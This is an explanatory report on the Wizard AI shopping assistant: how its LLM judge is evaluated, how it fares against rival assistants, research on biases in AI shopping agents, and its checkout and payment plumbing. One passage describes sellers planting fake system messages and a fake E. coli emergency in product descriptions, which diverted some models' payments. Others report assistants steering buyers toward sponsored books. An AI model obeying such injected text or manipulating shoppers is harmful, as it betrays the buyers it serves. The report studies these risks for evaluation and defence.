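Wizard's five runs must share most of their errors, which isn't surprising, since they are the same model with different amounts of randomness. If their errors were independent and each run was right 91% of the time, a majority vote would be wrong in only about 0.6% of cases, and Wizard wouldn't need people to check the verdicts. Its actual error rate is around 3.5%, even after people have checked a quarter of the verdicts.

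Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how often AI judges disagree with themselves and with each other. Two small OpenAI models compared pairs of answers on 29 tasks, 50 times for each question. On average, 13.6% of a model's preferences flipped when it repeated an identical comparison, so Wizard can reasonably treat such flips as a sign of doubt. But the two models agreed with each other only 76% of the time, less often than each agreed with itself. *The Coin Flip Judge?* concludes that the choice of judge may be a bigger problem than the randomness within one.

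*Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026) found a much more extreme case. Nine judges each graded 120 video-based items three times. Each judge was consistent with itself, but agreement between judges was 0.042 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another program correctly identified an evaluation's judge 77% of the time. Shopping requirements are usually more factual, so Wizard's judge is probably far less arbitrary. Still, a judge can have a habit, such as accepting "water-resistant" boots as waterproof, and repeat it in all five runs.

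A second model from a different company would expose more of these habits, but only if it made different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts the independence of judges' errors as one of four parts of reliability for this reason. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, says companies increasingly use LLM judges by default and examines whether agreement, within one model or between several, reliably indicates that an answer is correct. Training on human verdicts gives Wizard some protection, because its classifier can learn when agreement is misleading. The amount of protection depends on whether people keep checking verdicts that look safe.

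### Errors the review can miss

The judge's confident errors are the most worrying because nobody reviews them. In the round-number example, there are 31 among the 750 unreviewed verdicts. These errors also don't become training data, so the judge gets better at difficult cases but keeps making the same confident mistakes. And since Wizard uses the judge's verdicts to improve its ranking, a judge that accepts water-resistant boots as waterproof could lead the software to recommend more of them, which would raise the grades even as the recommendations got worse.

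This problem would be largely solved if people also graded a small random sample of the confident verdicts. Wizard must have had human grades for confident verdicts when it calculated the 69%, because otherwise it couldn't have known how many errors the review missed. But that figure describes the requests in the test. If the mix of requests changes, say from headphones to jackets, the system may catch a smaller share of errors, and Wizard would notice only if people were still grading a sample. Neither account of the system mentions ongoing sampling.

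The judge also misses out-of-date prices. If Wizard's record puts a pair of boots at $145 and the shop charges $165, the judge will correctly conclude that $145 is under $150. All five runs will agree, and nothing will indicate that a person should check the result. Fortune (2025) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained that shopping agents often show wrong prices and delivery estimates. Jassy was talking about rivals' technology, which he had an interest in criticising.

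The judge also can't grade products that Wizard never found or discarded early. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) separates coverage, whether a suitable product was among the candidates, from selection, whether the model then chose well. If Wizard discarded the best boots for a request because their data was incomplete, five merely adequate pairs could all pass. To find such failures, Wizard would have to compare its results with a list compiled in some other way, for instance by specialist reviewers.

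Even a perfect review would only predict what a trained evaluator thinks of the boots, and the shopper may still find that they rub. Returns and repeat purchases would be better evidence, but when people buy on retailers' own sites, Wizard has to rely on the retailers for much of that information.

### Bridgeford's comparison with other assistants

Bridgeford also compares Wizard with its competitors using simpler figures. She says general-purpose assistants give shoppable links 9% of the time and 54% of what marketplace agents show is advertising, while Wizard gives shoppable links 100% of the time and shows no ads. Wizard doesn't appear to have published the comparison's method, sample or date.

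Without them, even the meaning of the figures is uncertain. The 9% could be a share of all answers or only of answers to people who wanted to buy something. An explanation of how noise cancelling works doesn't particularly need a link to a shop. The 54% could mean that over half of the products shown were sponsored, or that over half of the answers contained at least one sponsored product.

The meaning of the 9% also seems to have changed. The headline of the PYMNTS interview from May describes 91% of AI shopping as "just chat with no checkout", and Bridgeford said in the interview that nine times out of ten AI tools deliver a "chat experience versus a shoppable experience". The 91% is almost certainly the 9% subtracted from 100%, but a link to a shop isn't a checkout. PYMNTS criticizes other agents for giving the shopper a link and then another tab, which is also how most of Wizard's results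 worked at launch. Wizard can claim 100% if links count, but it would have scored far lower on its own test if only checkout counted.

These figures don't measure whether a recommendation is good. A program that picked five products at random and linked to each would score 100% for links and 0% for ads.

### The lack of an independent test

As of early December 2026, nobody outside the company seems to have published a systematic test of Wizard's recommendations. Journalists described the service at launch but didn't compare its choices with anyone else's. The software review site G2 has a page called *Wizard AI Reviews*, but its description of an assistant "designed to revolutionize the online shopping experience" is marketing. SuperAnnotate wrote a much more informative account, but did so to attract customers.

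A basic test wouldn't take much work. Someone could give the same 200 requests to Wizard and two other assistants, remove the assistants' names from the results, check the prices on the shops' pages and have people grade the products. If each review took four minutes, as it did for Wizard's evaluators, the grading would take one person 40 hours.

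## What experiments show about AI agents that choose products

Until someone runs a test like that, the best outside evidence comes from experiments on other AI shopping agents. Researchers repeatedly ask a language model to choose a product, changing details such as the order of the products or a label on one of them. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025 that have since been replaced, so the exact figures are out of date, though some of the same weaknesses turned up again in 2026. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most researchers write their own requests and send them straight to a model, instead of testing a service that consumers use. Wizard, in contrast, puts a catalogue and ranking software between the shopper and its models.

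### Does a product's position change the choice?

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop whose page showed eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four. An AI agent had to buy the one that would suit a typical person. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight types of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, randomly changing the order of the listings and their prices, ratings, review counts and labels. In October 2025 they reported results for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which each made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices.

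The researchers summarised the choices with a formula that scores each listing on its position, price, rating and other features. The chance that the agent picks a listing is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight listings. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a listing's score and being in the second column added 0.557, compared with the bottom right corner, which counts as zero.

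If all eight listings are identical, the second one in the top row scores 1.781, and e to that power is 5.9. The bottom right corner comes to 1, and all eight together come to 22.0. The chances are therefore 27% and 4.5%, so moving the same product makes it almost six times as likely to sell. An agent that ignored position would choose each listing 12.5% of the time, but the formula gives these chances for Claude Sonnet 4:

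| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Bottom row | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |

By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 would choose the top left listing 37% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less affected, but its favoured row switched from the bottom to the top when Google replaced a preview version with the official release. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias also remained when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain text list of product data, so it doesn't come only from how the models read images.

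An experiment at Microsoft seems to contradict this. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which AI assistants ordered meals or hired contractors from businesses that also used AI agents. When the search results listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose each about equally often. Perhaps this is because the assistants could contact the businesses before deciding, while the agents in the mock shop had to choose from what was on the page. But the models took the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time and seldom took the third.

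The order in which an AI agent views products can affect its choice, but the effect varies by model. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between two products on separate pages, in more than 80,000 trials. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the product it opened first. When the two products had the same rating, most of the other models leaned towards the second, and GPT-5 showed no clear bias.

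Wizard's main ranking model should largely avoid this problem, because a cross-encoder scores each product separately, without using the order of the list. The bias could return if a language model then picks the final five from a longer list, even one made of structured data. Wizard could test for this by shuffling the candidates and checking whether the model picks the same five.

The Microsoft experiment is also a good reason for Wizard to filter products heavily before a language model chooses among them. When a search for restaurants returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit (the value of what they got minus the price) fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

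### Prices, ratings and labels

Allouah and colleagues also measured how ratings and labels changed the agents' choices. The table shows how likely an agent would be to choose a product after a single change, if it would otherwise choose that product 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
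| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose advertised products and much more likely to choose products the shop itself endorsed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "Overall Pick" label would have offset a 138% price increase.

The effect of a tenth of a star is more worrying because sellers can fake the increase. A product with 100 reviews averaging 4.3 stars needs only 17 fake five-star reviews to reach 4.4. Yet the agents didn't always choose the product rated 0.1 stars higher, even when the listings were otherwise identical. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to do so in 29% of trials.

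People seem to react to ratings much less than AI agents do. Cherep and colleagues also gave their pairs of products to 30 people. Having the higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 62 percentage points with GPT-5 and by 5 points with the people. With a sample this small, the 5-point effect could be chance, but the difference between GPT-5 and the people is too large for chance to explain.

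Always choosing the better-rated product can be rational for an agent that knows nothing else about the buyer, but these agents seemed to apply one simple rule at a time. When the ratings were equal, GPT-5 became 76 points more likely to choose the cheaper product. In a separate test of six models, telling an agent that the user had a tight budget made price outweigh almost everything else. That would be a mistake for the shopper in Wizard's example, who set a $300 limit and may be happy to spend all of it. Wizard's ranking combines several signals, so its choices should shift less abruptly, provided that the software doesn't treat every price limit as a request for the cheapest pair.

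A shop's name can also affect which products AI models choose, including newer models. In October 2026, Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which searched the web to answer 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. Among results that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position, all 12 models chose Walmart's products more often than those of an average site, by 11 percentage points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 24 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

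Some preference for a familiar shop is reasonable, since it may deliver and handle returns more reliably, but the agents' preference often outweighed what the user had asked for. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met an extra requirement and the agent chose only one of the two. If the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model tended to avoid, the agent typically chose the worse one 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the sites were reversed. The site's name was part of the cause, because every model chose the same item more often when it carried a preferred site's name.

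This result matters because Wizard compares many shops and says it focuses on "trusted brands and retailers". Hiding shop names weakened the preference in the experiment, so Wizard could hide them from the model that matches products to requests and score each shop's reliability separately. Wizard hasn't said whether it does this.

### Can sellers influence the choice?

Sellers can sometimes gain a lot of sales by rewriting a product's description, even without inventing features. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI model the sales figures for their mock shop and asked it to improve one product's description in each category without making anything up. They ran 200 trials before the change and 200 after. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the shopper, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites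 had no clear effect, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the monetary value of sentences in product descriptions. They showed a model two equivalent pairs of headphones, added a sentence to one description and raised that pair's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8%, and "Only a few left in stock" less than 2%.

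This work appeared in October 2026, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models vary a lot. For a version of Claude Sonnet, the two stronger sentences were worth less than 2% each. It is reasonable to pay extra for headphones that 10,000 people chose, but the agent accepted the seller's claim without checking it.

Structured data should protect Wizard from much of this, since a catalogue has fields for battery life and weight but probably not for "our best-selling model". Wizard's other sources may still expose it to some of these claims. Of the ten phrases that Cherep and colleagues tried, the most effective claimed that a product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. Wizard uses editorial content, so a real Wirecutter recommendation ought to count in its ranking. But a seller can type the same claim into a description, so the software has to check it against Wirecutter's own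 article.

Sellers can also plant instructions for the AI, a technique called prompt injection. In the Microsoft experiment, some businesses' descriptions contained fake system messages telling agents to choose them. A stronger version used a fake emergency, with a claim that competitors had closed because of an E. coli outbreak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the fake emergency. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the planted instructions often diverted all payments to the dishonest business.

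Wizard relies on small models, but its cross-encoder only produces a score, so it can't follow an instruction to choose a product. The greater risk is probably at the stage where software reads descriptions to fill in missing attributes. A seller can falsely call a product "sweatproof" without using any trick aimed at AI, and if that claim gets into the catalogue, the product will pass the filter for every gym request.

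### How often do agents meet every requirement?

In 2026, leading models still often failed to find a product that met all of a shopper's needs. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, June 2026) tested seven models on 662 tasks built from real Amazon listings, mostly for electronics and related goods. Each task had about ten requirements. Some were in the request, some were in a profile the agent could look up, and the agent could learn the others only by asking the right question. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 57.1% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 47.0%, compared with 39.6% for the older GPT-5.

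GPT-5.4 met 81% of the individual requirements. If its misses had been independent, it would have met all ten only about 12% of the time, so the misses must have been concentrated in certain tasks. Unstated needs were a large part of the difficulty. The seven models' average success rate fell from 51.8% on requests with at most one implied requirement to 27.2% on those with three or more. Wizard's headphones request implies at least four, two for the gym and two for travel.

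The agents did worst on requirements that depended on reviews, often because they hadn't found the relevant ones. In half of the failures where an agent did recommend a product, it had retrieved no review text for that product. Wizard may do better here because it can collect and organise reviews before anyone asks.

Agents also had trouble staying within budgets. *ComboShoppingBench*, from August 2026, has 291 tasks in which an agent fills a basket and applies coupons. GPT-5.5 completed 61.2% correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 49.5%. GPT-5.5 stayed within the budget 86% of the time when it reasoned at length first, and 62% when it didn't. That is another reason for Wizard to enforce the $300 limit with an ordinary filter.

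Scores depend heavily on the task. *ShopGym* (May 2026) reported that GPT-5 found a specified product on real shops' sites every time, but completed only 60.4% of tasks with many steps and correctly answered only 11.1% of questions about shipping policies. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (December 2025) reported that the best of ten models scored under 50% for shopping and that models tended to invent prices. In *ShoppingComp* (2025), human experts scored only 30.0% for finding the right products and GPT-5.2 scored 17.8%, so the model's low score partly reflects the difficulty of the test.

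Bridgeford's case for Wizard rests partly on its being built for shopping, and *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, September 2026) offers mixed evidence for the value of specialisation. The researchers tested AI agents in conversations with simulated customers who changed their minds or revealed their needs gradually. GPT-5 brought 71% of these conversations to a successful purchase decision. The researchers' own shopping agent, which keeps an explicit record of the customer's requirements, reached 82%. But DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 56% by itself and only 57% to 62% with five earlier shopping methods, well below GPT-5 without any special shopping software. So specialisation can help, but a stronger general model may help more, and companies like OpenAI and Google can improve their general models without working on shopping.

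*LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's general models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra on 169 consumer tasks in November 2026. The newer models did better, mainly because of better training in using computers and browsers. The most persistent failure was giving wrong information or a wrong recommendation, often because the model had missed something in the user's earlier conversations. The tasks cover much more than shopping, and shopping isn't scored separately.

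None of these percentages can serve as an estimate for Wizard. Most of the tests require a single answer, while Wizard has five chances to include a suitable product. But most also use one fixed catalogue. *AgenticShop* (2026) criticized existing tests for this in February, noting that they left out the wider exploration involved in real online shopping. Wizard has to search many shops and deal with duplicates and old prices.

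### When the shopper makes the final choice

Wizard lets the shopper choose among five products, so the shopper can skip a mediocre pair of headphones that ranks first because of a persuasive description. But if that description pushes a better pair down to sixth, the shopper won't see it.

AI assistants can also sway people. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes experiments in which people chose an e-book with an AI assistant's help. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), 2,012 people took part, and the researchers picked the sponsored books at random. People chose those books substantially more often when the assistant actively promoted them than when a conventional search page placed them prominently. Those who had talked to the assistant weren't significantly less willing to keep their book instead of taking $1. That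 is a crude measure of whether people chose well, but it gives no clear sign that they got books they didn't want.

Wizard says it shows no ads, so the experiment applies directly only if that changes or if commissions affect what it recommends. *Just Ask for a Table* (May 2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with 12 models and found that a short extra request from the user removed the effect in all of them, but this doesn't work for harmful sponsored products.

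*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* uses simulated shoppers to argue that an assistant can also influence a purchase through the questions it asks. Wizard asks follow-up questions, so it can influence purchases this way even if it ranks every product fairly. Its question about earbuds, for example, could remove half the candidates before the shopper sees any prices.

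## How a purchase is completed inside Wizard

After choosing one of the five products, a shopper usually follows a link and pays on the retailer's own site. For a few products, they can pay inside Wizard through native checkout.

As of early December 2026, Best Buy was apparently still the only retailer that Wizard had named as offering native checkout. The feature may not have covered everything Best Buy sells. Modern Retail's account implies that it did, but Wizard's *Why the most popular mobile shopping app is saying No to AI shopping* (2026), which summarises Jason Del Rey's newsletter *The Aisle*, mentions only "select Best Buy items".

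On the retailer's page, the shopper sees the current price and the full description, and can use loyalty points or a discount code. They may also have to create an account and type in an address and card number. Native checkout removes most of that typing, but Wizard then has to get the price, tax and delivery options from the retailer and send it the order and payment.

### A Best Buy order from start to finish

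Wizard and Best Buy haven't published how their connection works. The best guide is the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard for exchanging product, order and payment information between AI agents and sellers. Wizard joined the standard's early partners in March 2026, a month after the Best Buy launch, so the Best Buy connection probably began on something else. Modern Retail reported in February that Wizard was arranging direct access to retailers' checkout systems and building its own software for agent purchases. Any such system has to do much the same jobs, so an order for headphones probably goes like this:

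1. Best Buy sends Wizard its product data through a direct connection, which is how the headphones get into Wizard's catalogue.
2. The shopper decides to buy them, and Wizard sends Best Buy the product code, the quantity and the delivery address.
3. Best Buy's system confirms that the headphones are in stock and replies with the price, the sales tax and the delivery options.
4. The shopper picks a delivery option, checks the total and taps to approve it.
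5. Wizard sends Best Buy a payment token, and Best Buy uses it to charge the shopper's card.
6. Best Buy creates the order, sends back an order number and ships the headphones. It also handles any return.

The third step catches some out-of-date prices because Best Buy's reply contains the current price, but this only helps people who read the total before they tap.

Best Buy is very probably the merchant of record, the company legally responsible for the sale, including refunds and disputes. Sellers keep that role under the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), and according to its website, AI companies can add shopping "without becoming the merchant of record". Wizard likewise said in its March announcement that retailers stay in control of fulfilment and customer relationships. But Wizard's announcements don't name the merchant of record for a Best Buy order. A shopper can usually find the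 name on their card statement.

Stripe, the payments company that supplies much of this technology, is unlikely to be responsible for the goods. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* make the seller responsible for quality, returns and refunds, except for some digital products. However, those terms cover Stripe's own services for shoppers and may not apply to Wizard's checkout.

### How the Agentic Commerce Protocol works

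Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created ACP, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, and the current version dates from 17 April 2026. ACP is built around the checkout session, a basket of goods from one seller. An agent can send requests to create, retrieve, update, complete or cancel a session.

In an example from the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Getting started for Sellers*, an agent sends a $60 basket with the buyer's name and address. The seller's system replies with $5.40 in tax, two delivery options and a status of "not ready for payment", because nobody has chosen how to ship the goods. The agent then picks standard delivery. The seller's system adds $5 for delivery, raises the tax to $5.85 and changes the status to "ready for payment", with a total of $70.85. Delivery is taxable at this address, but the agent doesn't need that information because the seller's system recalculates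 everything.

Every reply contains the whole basket. If Wizard's copy and the seller's copy ever differ, the seller's copy counts.

The seller also sets prices and discounts, manages stock, fulfils orders and decides which agents to accept. It can keep its existing payment processor if that company supports the standard. Adyen, a competitor of Stripe, documents its own version of the same steps. Sellers can also ask for extra checks before a payment. The Agentic Commerce Protocol documentation lists address verification, biometric checks such as a fingerprint, and 3-D Secure, in which the cardholder's bank confirms who is paying.

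Businesses have only partial control over how their products appear in Wizard, although the protocol's website also promises them full control. A shop can supply the photographs and the description, but Wizard's ranking determines whether a shopper sees the product.

The standard also covers what happens before and after payment. Sellers can share their catalogues and send automatic updates about shipping, delivery and refunds. An agent can get permission to act for a buyer who has an account with a shop, which might let people keep earning loyalty points when they use native checkout.

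The protocol lost some momentum early on. ChatGPT's Instant Checkout was its first use, but Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported on 24 March that OpenAI had pulled back from native checkout to focus on helping people find products. Wizard had announced its ACP partnership the same month. Retailers that expected ACP to bring in orders from ChatGPT now have less reason to adopt it, and access to Wizard is a much weaker incentive.

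### What a Shared Payment Token does

Best Buy has to charge the shopper's card to complete a purchase. Stripe's Shared Payment Token, a limited credential, lets an agent such as Wizard start that payment without exposing the card details.

Stripe's *Build your checkout flow for agentic commerce* describes four steps. The shopper gives the agent a payment method, which Stripe stores. The agent asks Stripe for a token, specifying the seller, the amount and the payment method. It then sends the token to the seller, who uses it to take the payment. Wizard (2024) told users in its March 2024 privacy notice that outside companies process payments and that it doesn't store card details entered through its services. This fits with Stripe's steps, but the notice is almost two years older than the shopping agent.

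Each token works for only one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time. A sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a $10 limit and expires 24 hours after it is created, so a thief would get very little from stealing it. The seller sees the card's brand and last four digits, and may also get Stripe's estimates of whether the card is stolen or a bot is using it.

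A token stops working once the seller has charged the full amount, the token expires or the agent revokes it. Revoking a token blocks new payments but doesn't reverse completed ones. Those require a refund, which works like any other card refund, according to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*. That documentation still labelled the tokens a "private preview" in June 2026, though American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* reports that Etsy and Urban Outfitters were already using them.

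The token's limit protects the shopper from a dishonest seller, but it doesn't prevent Wizard's own mistakes. Wizard sets the limit to match the order, so if it puts the wrong $319 headphones in the basket, the token will still cover them. The shopper's approval is the only safeguard against such an error.

Other companies have made the approval step more explicit. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a version of Link, Stripe's digital wallet, that releases a token only after the shopper approves the agent's spending request. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that Walmart planned to let customers, from November, either approve each order or set the agent a limit of $50, $100 or $200. Wizard hasn't announced spending caps or said whether it uses Link.

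### Where Mastercard Agent Pay fits

Mastercard Agent Pay is Mastercard's system for card payments that AI agents make with the cardholder's authorization. At launch, Mastercard (2025) said that agents would have to register and pass verification before they could make payments, and that shops and banks would be able to see when an agent had started one. That should help banks tell real purchases by shopping agents from those made by fraudsters' bots.

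Agent Pay has its own tokens, which replace the card number on Mastercard's network. Stripe obtains one from Mastercard when a customer authorises an agent to buy things. The agent can use it with many sellers, whereas a Shared Payment Token (SPT) is for one seller and usually one order. For a Mastercard purchase in Wizard, the retailer would receive an SPT, and Stripe would use the Mastercard token behind it to send the payment through the network to the shopper's bank. Stripe assures sellers that they "interact only with SPTs", according to Payments Dive. Visa has an equivalent system that also works with Stripe's tokens.

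### One tap, two orders

Wizard also plans a universal cart that would hold goods from several retailers. In its launch announcement, Wizard said a single tap would "place orders across participating retailers". Each retailer would still make its own sale.

Suppose a shopper adds $249 headphones from Best Buy and a $60 case from another participating shop. Sales tax is 8% of the price of the goods. Best Buy delivers free, and the other shop charges $5.

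| | Headphones (Best Buy) | Case (other shop) | Total on the shopper's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $249.00 | $60.00 | $309.00 |
| Tax | $19.92 | $4.80 | $24.72 |
| Delivery | $0.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Total | $268.92 | $69.80 | **$338.72** |

If both shops used ACP, Wizard would open a checkout session with each of them, add the totals and show the shopper $338.72. After the tap, it would create one token for $268.92 and another for $69.80, since a token works for only one seller. The shopper would see two charges on the card statement and get two order numbers and two parcels.

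The shopper would lose some of the savings from a single large order. Many shops waive the delivery charge above a minimum spend, but headphones from Best Buy don't count towards the other shop's minimum.

If the case sells out before the tap, the other shop's reply will show that, and Wizard can ask whether the shopper still wants the headphones. Just after the tap, one order can succeed while the other fails, because none of the protocol's five requests covers two shops at once. Some shops may reserve stock when a session opens, which would make this rarer.

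Wizard could complete the headphones order first, so that the shopper wouldn't end up with a case and no headphones. If that order failed, Wizard could cancel the case and the shopper would pay nothing. If only the headphones went through, the shopper would pay $268.92 and Wizard could revoke the unused token. Wizard hasn't explained how its cart would handle one of the orders failing.

Each return would also involve only one shop. If the shopper sent back the case and the shop refunded everything except delivery, $64.80 would go back to the card and the headphones order wouldn't change. But a shopper who found the headphones uncomfortable and no longer needed the case would have to make two returns, possibly with different deadlines and postage charges.

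### What has launched so far

Wizard and its partners have announced much more than they have shown to be working.

| Date in 2026 | Announcement | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Native checkout with Best Buy | Live, at least for some products |
| 11 February | Universal cart | Apparently not launched |
| March | Partnership with Stripe on ACP | Wizard hasn't named a retailer that uses ACP with it |
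| 30 April | Mastercard Agent Pay through Stripe's tokens | Unclear |
| 9 September | Mastercard Agent Connect | Wizard expects to use it |

The evidence for Best Buy is fairly good. In early March, Wizard (2026) reported that Best Buy had highlighted the feature on its quarterly earnings call, and later that month Wizard described a native checkout catalogue "available today through Best Buy". Wizard was still working on the universal cart at the end of April. Its chief technology officer, Devang Kothari, said at a Stripe conference that the company was "going to be the first agent that supports the Universal Cart", according to the transcript in Stripe's *Building trust in agent-driven commerce*.

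Wizard has probably integrated Mastercard's Agent Pay, but there's no public evidence that a shopper has bought anything with it. The April announcement, as summarised by Wizard (2026), put the rollout in the second quarter of 2026. But on the same day, at the Stripe conference, Mastercard's Sherri Haymond talked about its payment tokens as if they were already live with Wizard. In August, Wizard (2026) announced a pilot of Insight Tokens, Mastercard's packets of spending information, and mentioned in passing its "integration of Mastercard Agent Pay". It didn't say whether any shopper had paid this way or which retailers would accept it.

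Agent Connect is at an earlier stage. Mastercard presents it as a single connection that lets agents reach many participating merchants without a separate link to each. An agent could look up products and stock, confirm the final price with tax and shipping, and pay with a card from any network. Mastercard (2026) lists Wizard among 12 companies "exploring new commerce experiences" that "expect to leverage" the product, although Bridgeford describes the benefits in the press release in the present tense, as though Wizard's shoppers already had them.

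Agent Connect could be valuable to Wizard, which had apparently added no retailer to native checkout in the ten months after launch. But most of the other companies on Mastercard's list handle payments or provide technology, and none is a large American retailer. Merchants would still choose which agents to work with.

### When an order goes wrong

Who pays for a bad order depends on what went wrong. If someone breaks into a shopper's Wizard account and buys headphones with the shopper's credit card, the federal Truth in Lending Act limits the shopper's liability to $50, and Mastercard's own policy usually reduces that to zero. Debit cards fall under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and the shopper's liability can reach $500 or more if they report the problem late.

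Using Wizard changes little if Best Buy takes the money but sends nothing or the wrong model, because the shop made the mistake. A credit card holder can dispute the charge as a billing error by writing to the card issuer within 60 days after it sends the statement. The issuer must settle the dispute within two billing cycles, and within 90 days at most. Federal law gives debit card holders no matching right over undelivered goods, so they rely on the card network's rules, which let their bank reverse the payment (a chargeback) and let the shop contest the reversal with evidence.

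It's much harder to get money back through the bank when Wizard makes the mistake. Suppose the shopper asked for over-ear headphones, Wizard put earbuds in the basket, and the shopper approved the order without noticing. Best Buy then shipped the earbuds, as ordered. The Truth in Lending Act doesn't treat a purchase as unauthorised if whoever made it had the cardholder's actual, implied or apparent authority, and the shopper approved this one. The debit card rules have a similar exception for payments by someone the cardholder gave access to.

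The shopper also can't easily escape the contract by arguing that software placed the order. Under the federal E-Sign Act, a contract can be valid even if software formed it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, lets people undo some errors they make when dealing with another party's software. But they lose that right if the software let them prevent or correct the error, and a screen that shows the order before the shopper taps to buy probably does that.

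In practice, the shopper would send the earbuds back. US law gives no general right to return an online purchase, so the return would depend on the shop's policy. Whether Wizard owes the shopper anything would depend on its terms of service and on state law.

Native checkout also makes it less clear when a product has been misdescribed. A cardholder can usually dispute a purchase that doesn't match its description. But Wizard adds to retailers' product data, and a shopper who buys inside Wizard may never see the retailer's page. If Wizard wrongly listed a pair of headphones as sweat-resistant and Best Buy made no such claim, the shopper could reasonably complain, but Best Buy could fairly reply that its own description was accurate.

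To address disputes about agents, Mastercard worked with Google to develop Verifiable Intent, a record of what the shopper authorised. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) explains that the record links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase, and that nobody can alter it undetected. When the shopper is present, it confirms that they approved the basket. Haymond said at the Stripe conference that the record feeds into Mastercard's chargeback system and that the card issuer sees it only if something goes wrong. Verifiable Intent also gives each party only the information it needs, so in the earlier example the shop selling the case wouldn't learn about the headphones.

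The record helps shops at least as much as shoppers. Haymond wants it to prevent "friendly fraud", in which customers dispute purchases they really made. If a shopper approved the wrong earbuds without looking, the record would be evidence against them.

A record would help shoppers more if Wizard began buying without asking each time. Kothari expects shoppers eventually to set a budget and some exceptions, with the agent consulting them only about large purchases. A record could then show that the agent had broken a clear rule, but it would be less useful if the instruction was ambiguous. A shopper who asked for headphones "under $300" might mean the label price, the price with tax or the total for the basket. The headphones are well within that limit, but the basket with the case costs $338.72.

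Even a perfect record doesn't determine who pays when an agent ignores its instructions. At the Stripe conference, Jennifer Lee of Stripe asked who is responsible for trust when agents do the buying, and Haymond replied that "it's everyone's responsibility". Who pays hardly matters for most headphones, because the shop will take them back. For a final-sale item, the shop could argue that it filled a valid order, and the bank could argue that it processed an authorised payment. Either Wizard or the shopper would then bear the loss.

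## What Wizard knows about shoppers and their spending

Mastercard also helps Wizard decide which products to recommend. On 6 August 2026, Wizard began a pilot of Mastercard's Insight Tokens, which give Wizard's software information about how people in the shopper's area spend. Wizard hopes to build a personal profile of each shopper too, which would require much more sensitive data.

### What the tokens contain

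Wizard says the tokens show which product categories are trending and how buying habits differ by region. During a shopping session, such as the headphones request, its software can use them to weigh "purchase propensity" (roughly, how likely people in the area are to buy something) alongside quality, reviews and price. Wizard also says that the tokens contain no individual transactions, card details or identifiable behaviour, and that it never stores the information or uses it to build profiles.

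Mastercard's *Insight Tokens*, a page for developers, also describes combined data that doesn't require access to anyone's individual transactions. The data covers areas as small as a ZIP+4, a nine-digit US postcode that often covers one side of a street or a single apartment building. Wizard hasn't said what size of area it uses. The size matters because average spending in an apartment building may reveal much more about one shopper than average spending in a city.

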